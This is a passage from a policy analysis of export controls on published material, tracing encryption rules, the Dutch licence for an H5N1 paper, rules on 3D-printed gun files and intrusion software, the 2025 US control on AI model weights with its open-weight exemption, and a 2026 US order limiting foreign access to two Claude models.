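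Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar (2016) repeated the exercise in *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* to argue against a different policy, compulsory "backdoors" that would let the authorities read encrypted data. They gathered product names from readers of Schneier's blog and newsletter, Wikipedia lists, app stores and web searches, and took most of their information from the products' websites. They found 865 products, 546 of them from outside the United States. About 44 percent of the foreign products were free and 34 percent were open source.

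The total for foreign products was lower than in 1999, but few of the old products appeared in the new list and neither team claimed a complete count, so the drop is little evidence that fewer products existed. Schneier and colleagues also found that some projects could move between countries easily. After the anonymous developers of TrueCrypt, a disk-encryption program, abandoned it in 2014, others continued it in at least three versions, which Schneier's team traced to France, Germany and Tanzania.

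Schneier and colleagues describe the 1999 survey as having shown that export restrictions "did nothing to reduce" the availability of encryption abroad. A count of products can't show this, because nobody knows how many there would have been without the controls. The count also doesn't measure use, which the National Research Council thought the controls had limited.

### Allies and the German alternative

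The United States needed other governments to adopt key recovery too, because otherwise foreign companies could sell products without it. In 1996 Clinton appointed an envoy, David Aaron, to persuade them, but most were not persuaded. The Global Internet Liberty Campaign's *Cryptography and Liberty 1999* (1999), a survey by groups opposed to controls, notes that the OECD's guidelines and a European ministerial declaration, both from 1997, favoured liberalisation and letting the market choose encryption. Wassenaar's members did not adopt key recovery in December 1998 either. In January 1999 France announced that it would relax its long-standing restrictions on the domestic use of encryption. In June the German cabinet promised that people in Germany could continue to develop and use encryption without restriction.

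American plans also made foreign buyers suspicious. According to the advisory group, European governments and competitors told customers that all American encryption contained a back door for the US government. The group considered this a misreading, "perhaps deliberately" so, but thought the emphasis on key recovery had damaged the credibility of American products. *The Wassenaar Arrangement and Controls on Cryptographic Products* (Gladman, 1998), a British critique, argued that no government would trust another country's product with its most important secrets, whether or not the rumours were true. Gladman also reported that some foreign companies now supported export controls because they kept American competitors out.

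Germany then helped pay for GnuPG, a free alternative to PGP that the German programmer Werner Koch began in 1997. Its developers kept American programmers from contributing encryption code because US export rules would have applied to it. In November 1999 the German economics ministry announced a grant of 318,000 marks, then about $170,000, to develop the program further and make it easier to use, including on Windows. This resembles what governments now call sovereign demand, because the state wanted its citizens and companies to have encryption that no foreign government could weaken or withhold, and it chose software whose source code anyone could inspect. But the grant was small, and it came two months after Washington had announced its change of policy.

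### What the January 2000 rule freed

The administration had already been relaxing its export controls. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a campaign group, used a machine costing less than $250,000 to find a 56-bit DES key in under three days. That September, the White House dropped the key-recovery condition for 56-bit products and allowed stronger ones to be exported to banks, health companies and online merchants in many countries. On 16 September 1999 it announced that it would relax the controls more generally, and the change took effect on 14 January 2000 with the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000).

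Who could buy a product now depended on how the exporter distributed it and whether the buyer was a government, rather than on key length.

| Export | Foreign buyers or users allowed without a licence | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Retail product | Anyone, including governments | Technical review first |
| Other finished product | Individuals and private organisations | Technical review first |
| Public source code, with no royalty on products made from it | Anyone | Notify the government, no review |
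| Public source code, with such a royalty | Anyone | Notify the government, no review |
| Unpublished source code | Individuals and private organisations | Technical review first |

Exports to seven countries that the United States accused of supporting terrorism, including Iran, Iraq and North Korea, remained restricted. Elsewhere, the review was less demanding than licensing. An exporter sent the Bureau a description of the product and could start selling to private buyers 30 days after the Bureau received a complete application, unless the Bureau objected. Officials said they would use reviews to classify products, not to delay or refuse sales. Some exporters still had to report what they sold and to whom.

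A programmer posting source code only had to email the government the web address or a copy of the code by the time it went online. Others who then used the code did not have to notify anyone. The programmer did not have to screen downloads or check where visitors came from, and posting the code publicly did not count as knowingly exporting it to a forbidden country. Foreigners could build products from it without an American review. By contrast, commercial exporters would still need lawyers to understand the definitions, according to FindLaw's *Problems Remain with New Rules Liberalizing Export of Software Products*.

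The government had given up most control over encryption sales to private buyers, but it was still trying to control sales to other states. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) lists the ability to review sales of strong encryption to foreign governments and military organisations as one of the policy's three foundations. An American company still needed a licence to supply a foreign ministry with a specialised encryption system, yet the ministry could download free American source code and build its own system without anyone having to seek permission.

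### Why the control gave way

Foreign supply is the explanation with the clearest support in the government's own documents. In the January rule, the administration recorded companies' fears that the European Union might free encryption exports between its members and to selected other countries, and promised to respond so that American exporters did not lose out. The EU did so later that year, and in October the Bureau of Export Administration responded by removing the 30-day wait and the distinction between government and private buyers for EU members and several other close partners.

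It is less clear that foreign supply caused the original decision of September 1999. George Washington University's *Survey of World Wide Availability of Cryptographic Products*, a page about the Hoffman survey, describes it as "arguably leading to changes" in the controls. The dates fit, since the survey team presented its results to Congress that June. But officials had known about PGP for eight years and about hundreds of foreign products for most of that time. By 1999, ignoring those products had become more damaging, because online banking and shopping now depended on encryption and companies such as Brokat were using it to win customers for much larger products.

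American industry responded to that cost with political pressure. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* follows two 1999 bills that would have loosened the rules. More than half of the House had co-sponsored one of them, but the House Armed Services and Intelligence committees rewrote it to preserve the government's powers, and neither bill became law. Congress might eventually have forced the administration to loosen the rules, but in September 1999 that was still uncertain.

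Court rulings can explain only part of the change. The White House announced the new policy while the Ninth Circuit's ruling for Bernstein still stood, and Junger won only after the rule was in force. The Bernstein ruling concerned source code, so it gave the government little reason to free commercial products, but it may well explain why public source code got the best treatment. The September policy relied on technical reviews before export, whereas the January rule let programmers post public code without a review if they notified the government. The Bureau said this was partly to take account of open-source development and did not mention Bernstein. But a notification requirement is a much easier limit on speech to defend than a licence, and government lawyers knew they might have to defend it.

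When its main allies refused to back key recovery, the United States lost its best remaining reason to keep export controls on encryption. While key recovery might still become an international standard, the government could use export licences to press American companies to adopt it. After the allies refused, that pressure left American companies selling a product that foreign buyers distrusted, while their competitors sold products without key recovery.

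Foreign supply and American commercial interests were therefore most likely the main cause together. The allies' refusal to restrict their own companies made the American export controls untenable, and the courts shaped the treatment of source code. The record does not show how officials weighed these reasons. Foreign governments mattered mostly through that refusal. Their own wish for encryption had much less effect, at least in the evidence from before September 1999.

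### What counts as published now

Rules on public encryption source code have loosened since 2000. Programmers used to have to email the government about any such code, but since 29 March 2021 they have had to do so only for "non-standard cryptography". *Commerce Eases Encryption Export Controls Reporting Requirements* explains that the term generally means secret or proprietary methods that no recognised standards body has adopted and nobody has published elsewhere. Goodwin (2021), a law firm's note, calls the 2021 change "a subtle but important win for free speech". Once programmers have sent any required notice, the export regulations don't cover their public source code, even if they charge royalties on products made with it.

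The general definition of "published" is in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 734.7 Published*. In the version current in August 2026, unclassified technology or software is published when someone has made it "available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination". The examples include:

- subscriptions open to anyone who wants to buy the material;
- libraries and other collections open to the public;
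- unlimited distribution at conferences or trade shows that the interested public can generally attend;
- posting on a website that the public can visit;
- sending a manuscript, dataset or algorithm to a journal, conference organiser or fellow researcher with the intention of making it public if it is accepted.

Published material is not subject to the export regulations, so its author needs neither a licence nor a licence exception. As with Wassenaar's public-domain exemption, material does not qualify if passing it on is banned, but it makes no difference whether the material is copyrighted, dangerous or available abroad. The last example protects some material before the public can see it. Authors normally decide for themselves whether their material qualifies.

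The definition has two express exceptions. The first is for encryption software, which remains controlled after publication unless its source code meets the conditions above. A program in object code is exempt from control only if the matching source code is also public. The second exception is for files posted online that a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool can use directly to make a firearm or its frame or receiver.

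## When published material was controlled anyway

A publication exemption can cover only material that is already public, or it can also cover the act of making material public. The difference hardly matters for an encryption program with copies all over the world, but it decides whether a government has any say before the release of a paper or file that only its author holds. American law mostly exempts the act too, so an author needs no licence to send a manuscript to a journal for publication. The Dutch government took a narrower view in 2012, when a virologist wanted to publish a paper on bird flu, and the United States has taken a much narrower one on files for printing guns.

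### A licence for a bird flu paper

In September 2011 Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam told a conference in Malta that his team had made an H5N1 bird flu virus that spread through the air between ferrets. Flu researchers use ferrets as stand-ins for people. The team wanted to publish the work in the American journal *Science*. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which had helped fund the research, asked a government advisory panel, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, whether publication was safe. In December the board recommended leaving out details that would help someone repeat the experiments.

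Under the plan that followed, only researchers and officials with a need to know would see the full paper. Nobody seems to have realised that this would bring the paper under export control. The American exemption for "fundamental research" applies only if researchers are free to share their results, so the paper lost it when its readership was limited, as Export Law Blog's *Bird Flu Research Flies Into Export Laws, Crashes, Then Burns* (2012) explains. When the board met again in March 2012, its international experts could read the revised work only because the American and Dutch governments had both issued special licences. WGBH's *Bird Flu Studies Mired in Export Control Law Limbo* (2012) adds that they read it on paper and had to give the copies back.

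Foreign demand for access also counted against the restriction. In February, a World Health Organization meeting had recommended full publication. *Influenza Virus Research and EU Export Regulations* (Enemark, 2017) reports that NIH's director, Francis Collins, then warned the board that withholding the methods might endanger a 2011 agreement on sharing flu viruses. Developing countries supplied many of the H5N1 samples, which they could withhold in return, and expected to benefit from the research. The board reversed its advice, by twelve votes to six in the case of Fouchier's paper. It had also received a revised manuscript, so the warning may not have been decisive.

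The Dutch government still insisted on an export licence. The European Union's control list included the virus and the technology for producing it, and the government considered sending detailed information about it outside the EU an export. Fouchier at first planned to publish without a licence. A ministry spokeswoman said doing so could bring up to six years in prison and a fine of about $102,000, according to CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*. Fouchier applied under protest on 24 April 2012 and received a licence without conditions three days later. *Science* published the paper in June. Enemark describes the demand for a licence as the first of its kind in Europe.

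### What the Dutch courts decided

Erasmus went to court to establish that the licence had never been necessary. Like the Wassenaar lists, the EU regulation exempted information in the public domain and basic scientific research. It defined basic research as work done mainly to gain new knowledge of fundamental principles, "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim or objective". *Setting the Publication of «Dual-use Research» Under the Export Authorisation Process*, by Charatsis, describes how the two sides applied these definitions.

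Fouchier argued that the work was in the public domain because the methods had been in the scientific literature for years and his team had only used them systematically. The ministry replied that known methods can produce unknown results, and that *Science* would hardly have accepted the paper if it contained nothing new. Fouchier also argued that the work was basic research because it aimed to understand how flu viruses come to spread through the air. The ministry accepted that the overall aim might be fundamental, but said the experiments had practical goals.

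In September 2013 the district court in Haarlem agreed with the ministry on both points. It read the exemptions narrowly because the regulation's main purpose was to prevent the spread of weapons of mass destruction. It found that the team's choices had led to new results, which were therefore not yet in the public domain, and that making the virus airborne was a practical goal. The court also refused to let scientists decide whether their own work was basic research. A UN Security Council resolution obliges states to control the spread of biological weapons, and the judges thought a state could not do so if researchers made that decision.

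The judges acknowledged that licensing could delay research but gave priority to non-proliferation. Fouchier had also complained that no other EU country would have demanded a licence for such a paper. The court dismissed this as hypothetical.

The reasoning on the public domain is hard to fault, since the exemption covers technology that "has been made available", and a manuscript on its way to a journal has not been. The reasoning on basic research is weaker, because almost any experiment has a practical goal if getting it to work counts as one. Charatsis traces the definition of basic research to an OECD manual designed to measure countries' research spending, not to identify dangerous papers.

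In July 2015 the Amsterdam appeal court annulled the ruling without deciding whether either exemption applied. Because Fouchier had received the licence, he had suffered no harm that a court could put right, so the Haarlem court should not have heard the case. The Dutch government still thought the process had vindicated its approach. In *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (Arms Control Law, 2015), the biosecurity specialist Koos van der Bruggen said the common opinion was that researchers still needed a licence, and that anyone who disagreed should go to court before applying for one. As far as van der Bruggen knew, neither court had said whether publishing in a Dutch journal that foreigners could read online would count as an export.

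The demand worked legally because the government only had to license a specific export, not publication to the whole world. The Dutch government's letter to parliament, *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)* (2012), describes the licence as permission to send the manuscript to the United States for publication in *Science*. The export therefore had a sender, a destination and a stated use. The authorities treated the author as the exporter because, as Charatsis explains, an author can withdraw a paper until it is published. A government could treat a developer's upload of weights to a foreign hosting site in much the same way.

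Applying the rule consistently would have taken a lot of work. The European Society for Virology estimated that Dutch scientists alone published about 100 papers a year with information on listed pathogens. The list also had gaps. Fouchier told CIDRAP (*Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings*, 2013) that the ruling did not apply to planned work on H7N9, another bird flu virus, because the regulation did not name it.

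The United States never required an export licence to publish either Fouchier's paper or a similar one by Yoshihiro Kawaoka, whose team worked in Wisconsin and Tokyo. Its exemption for fundamental research covers applied work if scientists ordinarily publish that kind of result and nobody has restricted the particular results. Charatsis points out that this test is weak because it can control a company's harmless trade secret yet exempt a dangerous academic discovery just because the researchers intend to publish it.

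### Gun files that stay under control

American officials abandoned this approach for computer files used to print guns. In January 2020, the government moved many firearms from the State Department's Munitions List to the Commerce Department's list. Under Commerce's usual rule, anyone could then have removed the files for printing those guns from control by posting them online. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took over the firearms through the rule *Control of Firearms, Guns, Ammunition and Related Articles* (2020), which therefore added an exception, section 734.7(c), to the definition of "published".

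Political opposition to the transfer made some such exception likely. Senator Robert Menendez had put a hold on the transfer in February 2019 over printed guns and the loss of congressional oversight, according to the Arms Control Association's *Controversial Firearms Rules Published*. Everytown, which campaigns for gun control, calls the exception inadequate in *The Commerce Department Could Hold the Key*. A group of state attorneys general sued on the day the government published the new rules, and a court order kept the files under the State Department's controls until 26 May 2021, when Commerce's exception took full effect.

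The exception covers a file for a firearm, or for its frame or receiver (the part that houses the firing mechanism), only if someone posts it online "ready for insertion" into the machine that would make it. BIS's *FAQs for the Commerce Categories I-III (final rule)* (2021) counts a design file as "ready" if ordinary software can turn it into machine instructions with little or no help from the user. Drawings and descriptions that need more work remain exempt once published. Because the exception is limited to internet posting, its wording doesn't cover a printed book, just as the old encryption rules didn't cover Peter Junger's printed chapter.

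Anyone who wants to post such a file needs a licence, and BIS has a policy of refusing such licences. It reasons that a public website releases the file to every country, including those under embargo. Asking visitors to declare that they are American is not enough, because the person posting the file must know who is downloading it and where they are. Violations can bring up to 20 years in prison.

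BIS also applies the rule to files that were online before it took effect, no matter how many people have downloaded them. Even if BIS licensed one person to post a file, the next person would need a separate licence to repost it. Unlike the American experts who advised on software controls in 1991, BIS does not consider a file's availability a reason to stop controlling it.

There is little evidence on whether this stopped the files from circulating. 3D Printing Industry's *U.S. Bureau of Industry and Security imposes EAR restrictions*, an article about the new rule, says gun files seemed "as prevalent as ever" on file-sharing sites. It gives no count, and because the rule was so new, the remark is better evidence about the State Department's earlier controls. Export law also lets Americans keep the files and print guns at home, subject to other laws, so many people can hold copies and could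 upload them anonymously. The rule probably discourages companies and organisations from hosting the files openly in the United States, but it is unlikely to prevent many anonymous uploads.

### Intrusion software and the cost of private warnings

During the Arab Spring uprisings, which began in late 2010, it emerged that repressive governments were using Western surveillance software to spy on dissidents. Lawfare's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* describes how campaigners in Britain and France pressured their governments and the companies involved. In 2013 Wassenaar's members added an entry on "intrusion software", which gets past a computer's defences to take data or change how its programs run.

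The entry covered the systems that operators use to deliver and command intrusion software, and the technology for developing that software, but not the software itself. The drafters were aiming at companies that sell surveillance systems to governments, but security researchers also handle information about how to break into computers. To report a software flaw convincingly, a researcher often has to show its maker how an attacker could use it. That explanation could count as technology for developing intrusion software, and sending it to a maker abroad could require a licence.

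Virus Bulletin's *Vulnerability disclosure and botnet takedown not to be hindered by Wassenaar Arrangement* (2017) describes a similar worry about botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers that criminals control remotely. Defenders in different countries share the criminals' control tools to shut the networks down, and the entry's wording could have hindered this sharing too.

The Commerce Department proposed its version of the entry in May 2015. Many commenters objected that the wording would discourage legitimate research worldwide and harm American security, according to Learn Export Compliance's *Cyber Surveillance Export Control Reform in the United States Update*. Instead of adopting the text, the US government took it back to Wassenaar, a move that the software industry group BSA (2017) welcomed. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who joined the talks, wrote in The Hill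 that the members had agreed on clarifications about reporting flaws and responding to attacks. Researchers no longer needed a licence to share technology across borders for those purposes.

The eventual American rule follows the revised text. It controls items specially designed to generate, deliver or command intrusion software. However, Akin Gump's *U.S. Department of Commerce Implements New Export Controls* notes that the rule broadly authorises legitimate security work and focuses on malicious uses and particular countries and governments. BIS was still revising its guidance on the rule in 2022, more than eight years after the original entry.

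The usual exemptions for public material, Wassenaar's and the American one, covered published code, so it was never the main problem. Under the 2013 wording, someone could post a working attack for anyone to download without a licence, but might have needed one to warn a single foreign manufacturer privately. The 2017 changes removed most of this perverse incentive by exempting private warnings, and did not change the rules for published code.

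This exemption probably did little to weaken the control, because companies that sell surveillance tools to governments have strong reasons to keep their code secret. Developers of open-weight models publish their main product, so the same exemption would leave it entirely uncontrolled.

### Already public, or about to be

The table sets out the three positions, taking the American version of the intrusion-software control.

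| Control | Material already public | Making new material public | Private sharing abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch rule on flu research | Exempt | Licence needed to send the paper outside the EU | Licence needed |
| US rule on gun files | Still controlled | Licence needed, normally refused | Licence needed for most foreigners |
| US rule on intrusion software | Exempt | Exempt | Licence needed in some cases, but not for reporting flaws |

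The gun-file rule is the strictest as written, but the Dutch rule was easier to enforce. The authorities knew who held the manuscript. Fouchier, its author, worked for a public institution, wanted a respected journal to print the paper and had good reason to fear prosecution. That gave officials time to consult experts before the details were out, although he had already announced the main result in Malta. The government granted the licence, so it is unknown whether the rule would have survived a refusal. The gun-file rule has to be enforced against people who already have the files and whom officials may be unable to identify.

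An unreleased AI model is more like the manuscript. Unless someone has stolen a copy, only the developer has the weights, and officials know where to find the developer. Once the weights are online, they are more like the gun files, and a government would give up little control by exempting them. But if it exempted the act of publishing weights, it would leave the decision to the developer at the last point where blocking the release could make much difference.

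Developers might still say, as Fouchier did, that a work contains nothing new because everything in it came from public sources. Enemark answers that gathering scattered information into one clear account reduces the time and skill a reader needs, so publishing it can add to the danger. The argument is weaker still for AI models. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) points out that a model trained entirely on public data can produce new combinations and insights, which may count as controlled information.

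A rule that exempts published material from control can make it harder to share work cautiously than to release it in full. The flu researchers ran into this problem when they agreed to limit their readership, and the 2013 intrusion-software entry threatened to create it for people reporting software flaws. AI companies now face a similar problem when they test whether their models could help someone make biological weapons. The results are confidential, so they do not count as published, and showing them to a foreign expert in a San Francisco office can be a deemed export. Licences can take a month or more, while companies may want to finish testing within weeks. Bloomfield and colleagues report that in October 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for a general authorisation to do such tests.

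For flu research, Enemark proposes a permit that lets an author send the full findings to a list of approved recipients. Without a similar permit for model weights, a developer could need a licence to let a few foreign safety testers examine a model but not to release it publicly.

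## The 2025 US rule on model weights and its exemption for open models

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the US Commerce Department put AI model weights on its export control list for the first time. The new entry, 4E091, was a small part of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a long rule that dealt mostly with AI chips. The rule required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 or more operations. It exempted published weights, and also some closed models, depending on how good the best open model was.

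BIS chose to control weights because they are the hardest part of a model to reproduce. Other developers can often read about a model's design or work it out, but training the weights takes thousands of advanced chips and several months. BIS also worried that safeguards could be removed, and thought a single leak to a terrorist group could be disastrous.

### What the entry controlled

BIS used training compute as a stand-in for ability, reasoning that a model of a given design generally improves with more compute. It set the threshold at 10^26 partly because models below that level were already stored around the world and available from foreign sources, so it thought controlling them would be pointless. Government experts expected the next generation of models, above the threshold, to make it much easier to do things that threaten national security.

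For the simplest kind of model, the entry counts about six operations per weight for each piece of training data: two for running the model and four for calculating how to correct it. A model with a trillion weights, trained on 15 trillion pieces of text, would use 6 × 10^12 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^25 operations and fall below the control threshold. Training it on 17 trillion pieces would take 1.02 × 10^26 operations, so it would need a licence.

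Fine-tuning counts towards the total number of training operations, but collecting the data does not. BIS made an exception for cases where more than a tenth of the training operations use unpublished data generated by a single model. The operations spent generating that data then count too, and if that model's weights are private, the operations used to train it count as well. A developer therefore couldn't stay under the threshold by training a small model mainly on the output of a large closed one.

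The licence requirement applied worldwide, but companies based in the United States or 18 partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan, could receive the weights without a licence if the site storing them met security conditions. The site could be anywhere except Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, such as China and Russia. These companies could also let their permanent foreign employees work with the weights without a deemed-export licence. BIS would normally refuse applications to send weights to anyone else.

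Poland, India and Singapore were not among the partners. An American company could have run a controlled model in a Warsaw data centre, but a Polish ministry could not normally have obtained the weights. Unlike the June 2026 order against Anthropic, the rule put no new restrictions on hosted access, so the ministry could still have used the model through an app or API. A ministry that feared being cut off and wanted its own weights would have had a reason to choose an open model, much as Reinhold expected of encryption buyers in 1998.

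The control also covered some weights made abroad. BIS treated a data centre as a factory and its chips as major components, so closed weights above the threshold fell under American law if they were produced on chips that American law already controlled. A French company that trained such a model in France on advanced Nvidia chips would have needed an American licence to send the weights to a Brazilian customer. Further training on other chips would not have changed this. BIS also told American cloud companies to be wary when a subsidiary of a company from outside the favoured countries rented their computers to train such a model, and to ask whether the customer planned to export the weights.

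### Why BIS left open weights alone

Open weights were already exempt from export control under BIS's general definition of "published", and a note to the entry confirmed this. To control them, BIS would have had to add an exception to the definition, as it had for files for making guns. The note did not require developers to notify the government, although programmers must do so for some encryption code.

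BIS justified the exemption by saying that the benefits of letting developers publish weights without a licence "currently outweigh the risks posed by those models". It said that small research groups could use open models to study safety and defences against cyberattacks, and that small companies could build products for which the big AI developers lacked the expertise, as they had with many of the best translation applications. Governments and independent researchers could also examine the models' risks for themselves. BIS did not mention foreign governments that wanted a model nobody could withdraw.

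The risks looked modest to BIS because open models were behind closed ones. No open-weight model was known to have been trained with as many as 10^26 operations, and BIS believed that closed-model developers had private methods that produced more capable models with the same computing power. It promised to keep watching for greater risks, but it did not say how capable an open model would have to become before it reconsidered the exemption.

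Companies could also train an open model further, keep the result private and export it without a licence. The additional training could not exceed 2.5 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of the figure used in the exemption for weaker closed models, whichever was higher.

### How open releases raise the floor

BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model if a more powerful one was free to download. It therefore exempted closed models that were less powerful than the best open one, even if they were above the 10^26 threshold. In the wording of the entry, this works as follows:

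1. Find the most capable published model, using a combination of common benchmarks.
2. Estimate how many operations it would take to train an equally capable model with the most efficient published methods.
3. Exempt every closed model trained with fewer operations than that.

The rule allowed exporters to apply the test themselves if BIS, or the US AI Safety Institute and the Energy Department, had published guidance. Otherwise they could ask BIS for a ruling.

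Suppose three American companies have closed models, A, B and C, trained with 1.5 × 10^26, 3 × 10^26 and 8 × 10^26 operations. At first, matching the best open model would take only 5 × 10^25 operations, so the ordinary threshold applies and all three models need licences. Stronger open models then appear, from a different country each time. (All these figures are invented.)

| Best open model | Operations needed to match it | Effective threshold | Closed models that need a licence |
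|---|---|---|---|
| The original one | 5 × 10^25 | 10^26 | A, B and C |
| A Chinese company's release | 2 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^26 | B and C |
| A French company's release | 5 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^26 | C |
| An American company's release | 10^27 | 10^27 | None |

American officials would have no say over the Chinese or French release, yet either one would free an American closed model from control, because the definition of "published" does not depend on who published the weights or where. In effect, the best open model anywhere sets the capability level below which the rule does not control closed models.

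The control would still apply to the newest closed models while they were far enough ahead of open ones. AISI's estimate of how far open models lag in hacking suggests that this might be a matter of months, although the US rule's test used general benchmarks.

The floor can rise, but to give exporters certainty, BIS specified that the number of operations "should not decrease with algorithmic improvements". Suppose that, after the Chinese release, someone publishes a training method that halves the computing power needed. Matching the Chinese model now takes 10^26 operations, but the floor stays at 2 × 10^26. A closed-model developer could use the new method and 1.9 × 10^26 operations to train a model well ahead of the best open one, and export it without a licence.

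BIS refers to "less powerful" closed models in its explanation, but the entry only counts the operations used in training. It can therefore leave uncontrolled a closed model that is better than any open one, and still control one that is worse than an open model if its developer used a lot of computing power inefficiently.

The allowance for further training of open models also grows. After the French release, it is a quarter of the floor, or 1.25 × 10^26 operations. A company could then add more private training to an open model than the original threshold allowed for an entire closed model, and the result would still be exempt.

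### An entry nobody enforces

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule. According to *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025), Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told officials not to enforce the rule, and the bureau planned to publish a formal rescission and, later, a replacement.

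According to the announcement, the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Foreign governments' resentment was therefore one of the stated reasons for dropping the rule, but not for exempting open weights. The ranking of countries mattered most for chips, and the announcement contained no specific criticism of the control on weights.

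Because a press release does not repeal a regulation, the export regulations would remain unchanged until the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a formal notice, as the law firm Baker McKenzie pointed out in its note *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs*. The bureau's official record of the rule (BIS, 2025) lists the planned action as "Rescinding: Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion".

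More than a year later, the control was still law. eCFR's *Regional stability*, part of the government's online edition of its regulations, still included the worldwide licence requirement for 4E091 on 8 June 2026. On 7 August, eCFR's *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)* still let companies from the favoured countries receive weights covered by the entry. Officials had orders not to enforce the control, but a later administration could presumably reverse those orders without writing a new rule, as long as the entry was still there.

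### Frontier models below the threshold

Enforcing the rule would have had less effect than BIS expected, because Anthropic's models needed less computing power than outsiders thought. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded to a disclosure by OpenAI by publishing similar internal data on Anthropic's progress in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reported that most Claude models released in 2026 had used fewer than 10^26 operations. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic founder, said these included models that had advanced the frontier, and that many had used far fewer.

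The figure includes the later stages of training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. But the word "most" allows for exceptions, and a reply to the post notes that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more. BIS's counting method could also give higher totals than Anthropic's. If a smaller Claude model had learned enough from data generated by a larger one, the larger one's training would count toward the smaller one's total.

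Even so, the rule would probably have left most of the year's Claude models uncontrolled from the day they were finished, even if no open model could match them. BIS had expected serious dangers to begin at around 10^26 operations. It could have lowered the threshold by amending the rule, but the only automatic adjustment raised it. China's draft export controls use the same threshold, so they have the same weakness.

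As models take less computing power to train, it also becomes harder to limit who can train them. backslashN worries that plans for international agreements rely on monitoring large groups of chips, while smaller, unmonitored groups may soon be enough to train a dangerous model. The reply expresses less concern, estimating that a model as strong as Fable would still take about 10^26 operations to train with the latest methods.

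BIS had said it would consider better measures of ability if they became available. One candidate is pretraining loss, which measures how well a model can compress text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that AI companies use it to set limits on their own progress. But Kaplan notes that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. An export control based on it could therefore miss some of the abilities that most worry governments.

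### Whether the exemption emptied the rule

The exemption is easiest to defend if the rule was meant to delay the spread of advanced weights, not prevent it. BIS wanted the most advanced weights to spread in stages, so that governments and developers could study each generation and prepare for its risks. For that purpose, it made sense to guard the newest closed models against theft and diversion until an equally good model was public. Further controls would have reduced American companies' sales without keeping the capability from anyone. The National Academies' subpanel had given the same warning about software in 1991.

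Controlling open weights would have had no immediate effect, since BIS knew of none above the threshold. Later, it might have restrained American developers while Chinese developers kept publishing. BIS could have claimed authority over Chinese open weights trained on US-controlled chips, as it did over foreign closed weights, but it had little power to make a developer in China take the weights down.

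Critics can reply that publishing weights brings about everything BIS feared, yet the exemption had no upper limit. BIS would normally have refused the developer of model C a licence to send the weights to one Polish hospital, even if the hospital kept them under tight security. But the developer could have posted them online for anyone to download, including people in countries under an arms embargo, without getting a licence or notifying the government. BIS's promise to monitor the risks would not have helped much, because it might have learned of a dangerous model only after people had downloaded it.

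This criticism is persuasive about future open models, but it overstates the harm the exemption did in January 2025. BIS had compared the benefits and risks of the open models that existed then, which were weaker than the best closed ones and below the threshold. That comparison did not justify exempting a much stronger model in advance. Few companies that sell access to a model worth hundreds of millions of dollars would give it away just to avoid a licence, so the danger came mainly from developers who already published their weights and were catching up.

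## The June 2026 US order cutting foreigners off from two Claude models

The 2025 rule let foreigners keep using American models through an app or API, as long as the weights stayed where they were. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted that use too, ordering Anthropic not to let foreigners use two new Claude models without a licence. Anthropic responded by switching both off worldwide. Foreign governments had already found over the previous two months that the company's best model could be hard to get, although until June access was mainly Anthropic's decision.

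### Who could use Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not put it on general sale. The model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company feared what hackers would do with it. Anthropic gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could repair their systems first. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*, the inner circle was 12 American technology companies, including Apple, Microsoft and Amazon, with about 40 other organisations outside it.

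Among foreigners, the British had the best access to the model. AISI tested it in April and found that it was the first to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. In the middle of that month, Anthropic said it would offer the model to British financial institutions within a week. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026) reports the announcement but not whether Anthropic followed through. The European Commission's spokesman said it had tried for weeks to get access and failed, according to a news report, *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. Meanwhile, OpenAI was sharing a cybersecurity model of its own with the Commission's AI Office and with European governments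 and businesses.

The White House had already opposed Anthropic's plan to extend Mythos access to 120 companies, according to The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026), which cited the Wall Street Journal.

The Commission was asking for hosted access rather than weights, and sovereign demand played little part at this stage. No open-weight model could do what Mythos Preview did, so a government that wanted this ability, or to know how dangerous it was, had to ask Anthropic.

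### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one new model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. A week earlier the president had signed an executive order setting up voluntary government testing of such models.

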